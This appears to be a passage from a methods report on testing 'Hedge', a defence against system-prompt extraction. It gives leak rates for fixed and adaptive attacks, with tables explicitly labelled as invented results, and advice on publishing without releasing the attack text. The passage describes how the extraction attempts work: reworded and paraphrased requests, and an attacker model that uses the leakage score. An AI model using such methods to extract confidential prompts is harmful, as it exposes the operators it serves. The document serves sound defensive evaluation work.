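| Leakage metric | An answer leaks if it reveals any protected rule, according to a word-overlap test or a judge. |
| Utility floor | On 20 ordinary questions per prompt, quality falls by at most 0.3 points out of 10 and Hedge blocks at most 2% of answers. |
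| Main result | Share of test prompts that leak within 50 adaptive requests |

The adaptive attack is a language model that rewrites its requests after each answer. It also receives the true leakage score.

Each row of the next table covers 6,000 attempts with Hedge and 6,000 without. The intervals come from resampling whole prompts.

| Version (invented results) | Leaks without Hedge | Leaks with Hedge | 95% interval with Hedge |
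|---|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 61% | 1.0% | 0.4–1.7% |
| Synonyms | 58% | 1.2% | 0.6–2.0% |
| Random swaps | 44% | 0.8% | 0.3–1.5% |
| Paraphrases | 60% | 3.0% | 1.9–4.2% |
| Original requests, restructured hidden prompt | 57% | 1.4% | 0.7–2.3% |

With Hedge in place, people read every answer that the judge or the overlap test flagged, so these figures contain no false alarms from the judge. They also read 1,500 random unflagged answers and found no leaks, so at most about 0.2% of the unflagged answers could be leaks. Without Hedge, there were too many leaks to read, so the tester corrected the judge's rate using a separate set of labels.

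Paraphrasing raised the leak rate by 2.0 percentage points (paired interval 1.0 to 3.0). Random swaps had the lowest leak rate, but they also made the requests less effective without Hedge, so the low rate doesn't show better protection. The leak rate averaged 1.5% over the four kinds of request. To estimate the worst case, the tester picked the request that leaked most on the practice prompts. It leaked in 9% of attempts on the test prompts (interval 6–13%). Picking the request from the test results would have exaggerated the rate, because the highest of 80 noisy figures is partly due to luck.

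The next table gives the share of the 100 test prompts that leaked at least once within each budget:

| Requests per prompt (invented results) | Fixed requests, with Hedge | Adaptive attack, with Hedge | Adaptive attack, without Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4% (2–10%) | 62% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% (12–27%) | 98% |
| 50 | 23% | 41% (32–51%) | 100% |

On ordinary questions, quality fell by 0.1 points (interval 0.0–0.2), and Hedge blocked 1.1% of answers (interval 0.6–1.9%). Both intervals are within the plan's limits.

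The data support two conclusions about prompts like those tested. Hedge reduced the share of prompts that an informed attacker extracted within 50 requests from 100% to 41%, with little loss of usefulness, and paraphrased requests got past it more often than the originals.

Hedge stops 98.5% of single attempts with the fixed requests, but an attacker who adapts and keeps trying gets two in five prompts. The test also did not cover inversion. The results therefore do not support the broader claim that "Hedge stops 98.5% of attacks, even reworded ones, so it keeps system prompts secret."

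A better plan would have used more prompts and fewer repeats. If *ρ* is 0.1, the 6,000 attempts in each row are equivalent to about 870 independent trials. Sending each request once to 300 prompts would also take 6,000 attempts, but they would be equivalent to about 2,070. The margin of error for the main result depends only on the number of prompts. It is nearly 10 percentage points with 100 prompts, and reducing it to 5 would take about 370.

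### Publishing the result without the attacks

The published report needs to define "leak rate". Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that attack success rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing. One study may count single attempts while another counts the best of many. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks. Repeating unchanged requests had a success rate of 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases and 50% when a model judged the answers.

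A table with one row per attempt is the most useful thing to publish. Each row should identify the hidden prompt, original request, rewording and repeat, and give the share of words changed, the judge's verdict, any human label, and whether the model refused or the filter blocked the answer. Other researchers can then recalculate every average and interval, group the attempts differently or apply a stricter budget. They also need the plan, the exact model version and sampling settings, the judge's instructions and the analysis code.

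The results table should also include failed runs, because recording a timed-out request as "no leak" makes the defence look better than it is. *PACE* (2026), a paper on protecting AI agents that use tools, reports technical failures as a separate rate and removes any result from its main table if more than 5% of the runs failed.

The tester can report all this without publishing the attack text. The table can identify each request by a code number and a general description, such as "asks for a translation". The tester can also publish a cryptographic hash of each request, a short string computed from its text, to prove later that the request wasn't changed after the test. Hidden prompts written for the test can be published because they don't protect anything.

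Code numbers let others check the arithmetic, but not whether the requests were good or the judge scored the answers correctly. For that, the tester can give the full material to researchers who agree to keep it private, or run other people's defences against the withheld requests and return the results.

If the attacks work on real products, researchers should tell the companies before publishing. Yang and colleagues reported their findings to all six platforms in their study of deployed applications. All six acknowledged the reports, and Alibaba and Baidu classified the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities. An attack optimised against a particular defence needs the most caution, because anyone who has the attack text can use it without repeating the search that produced it.
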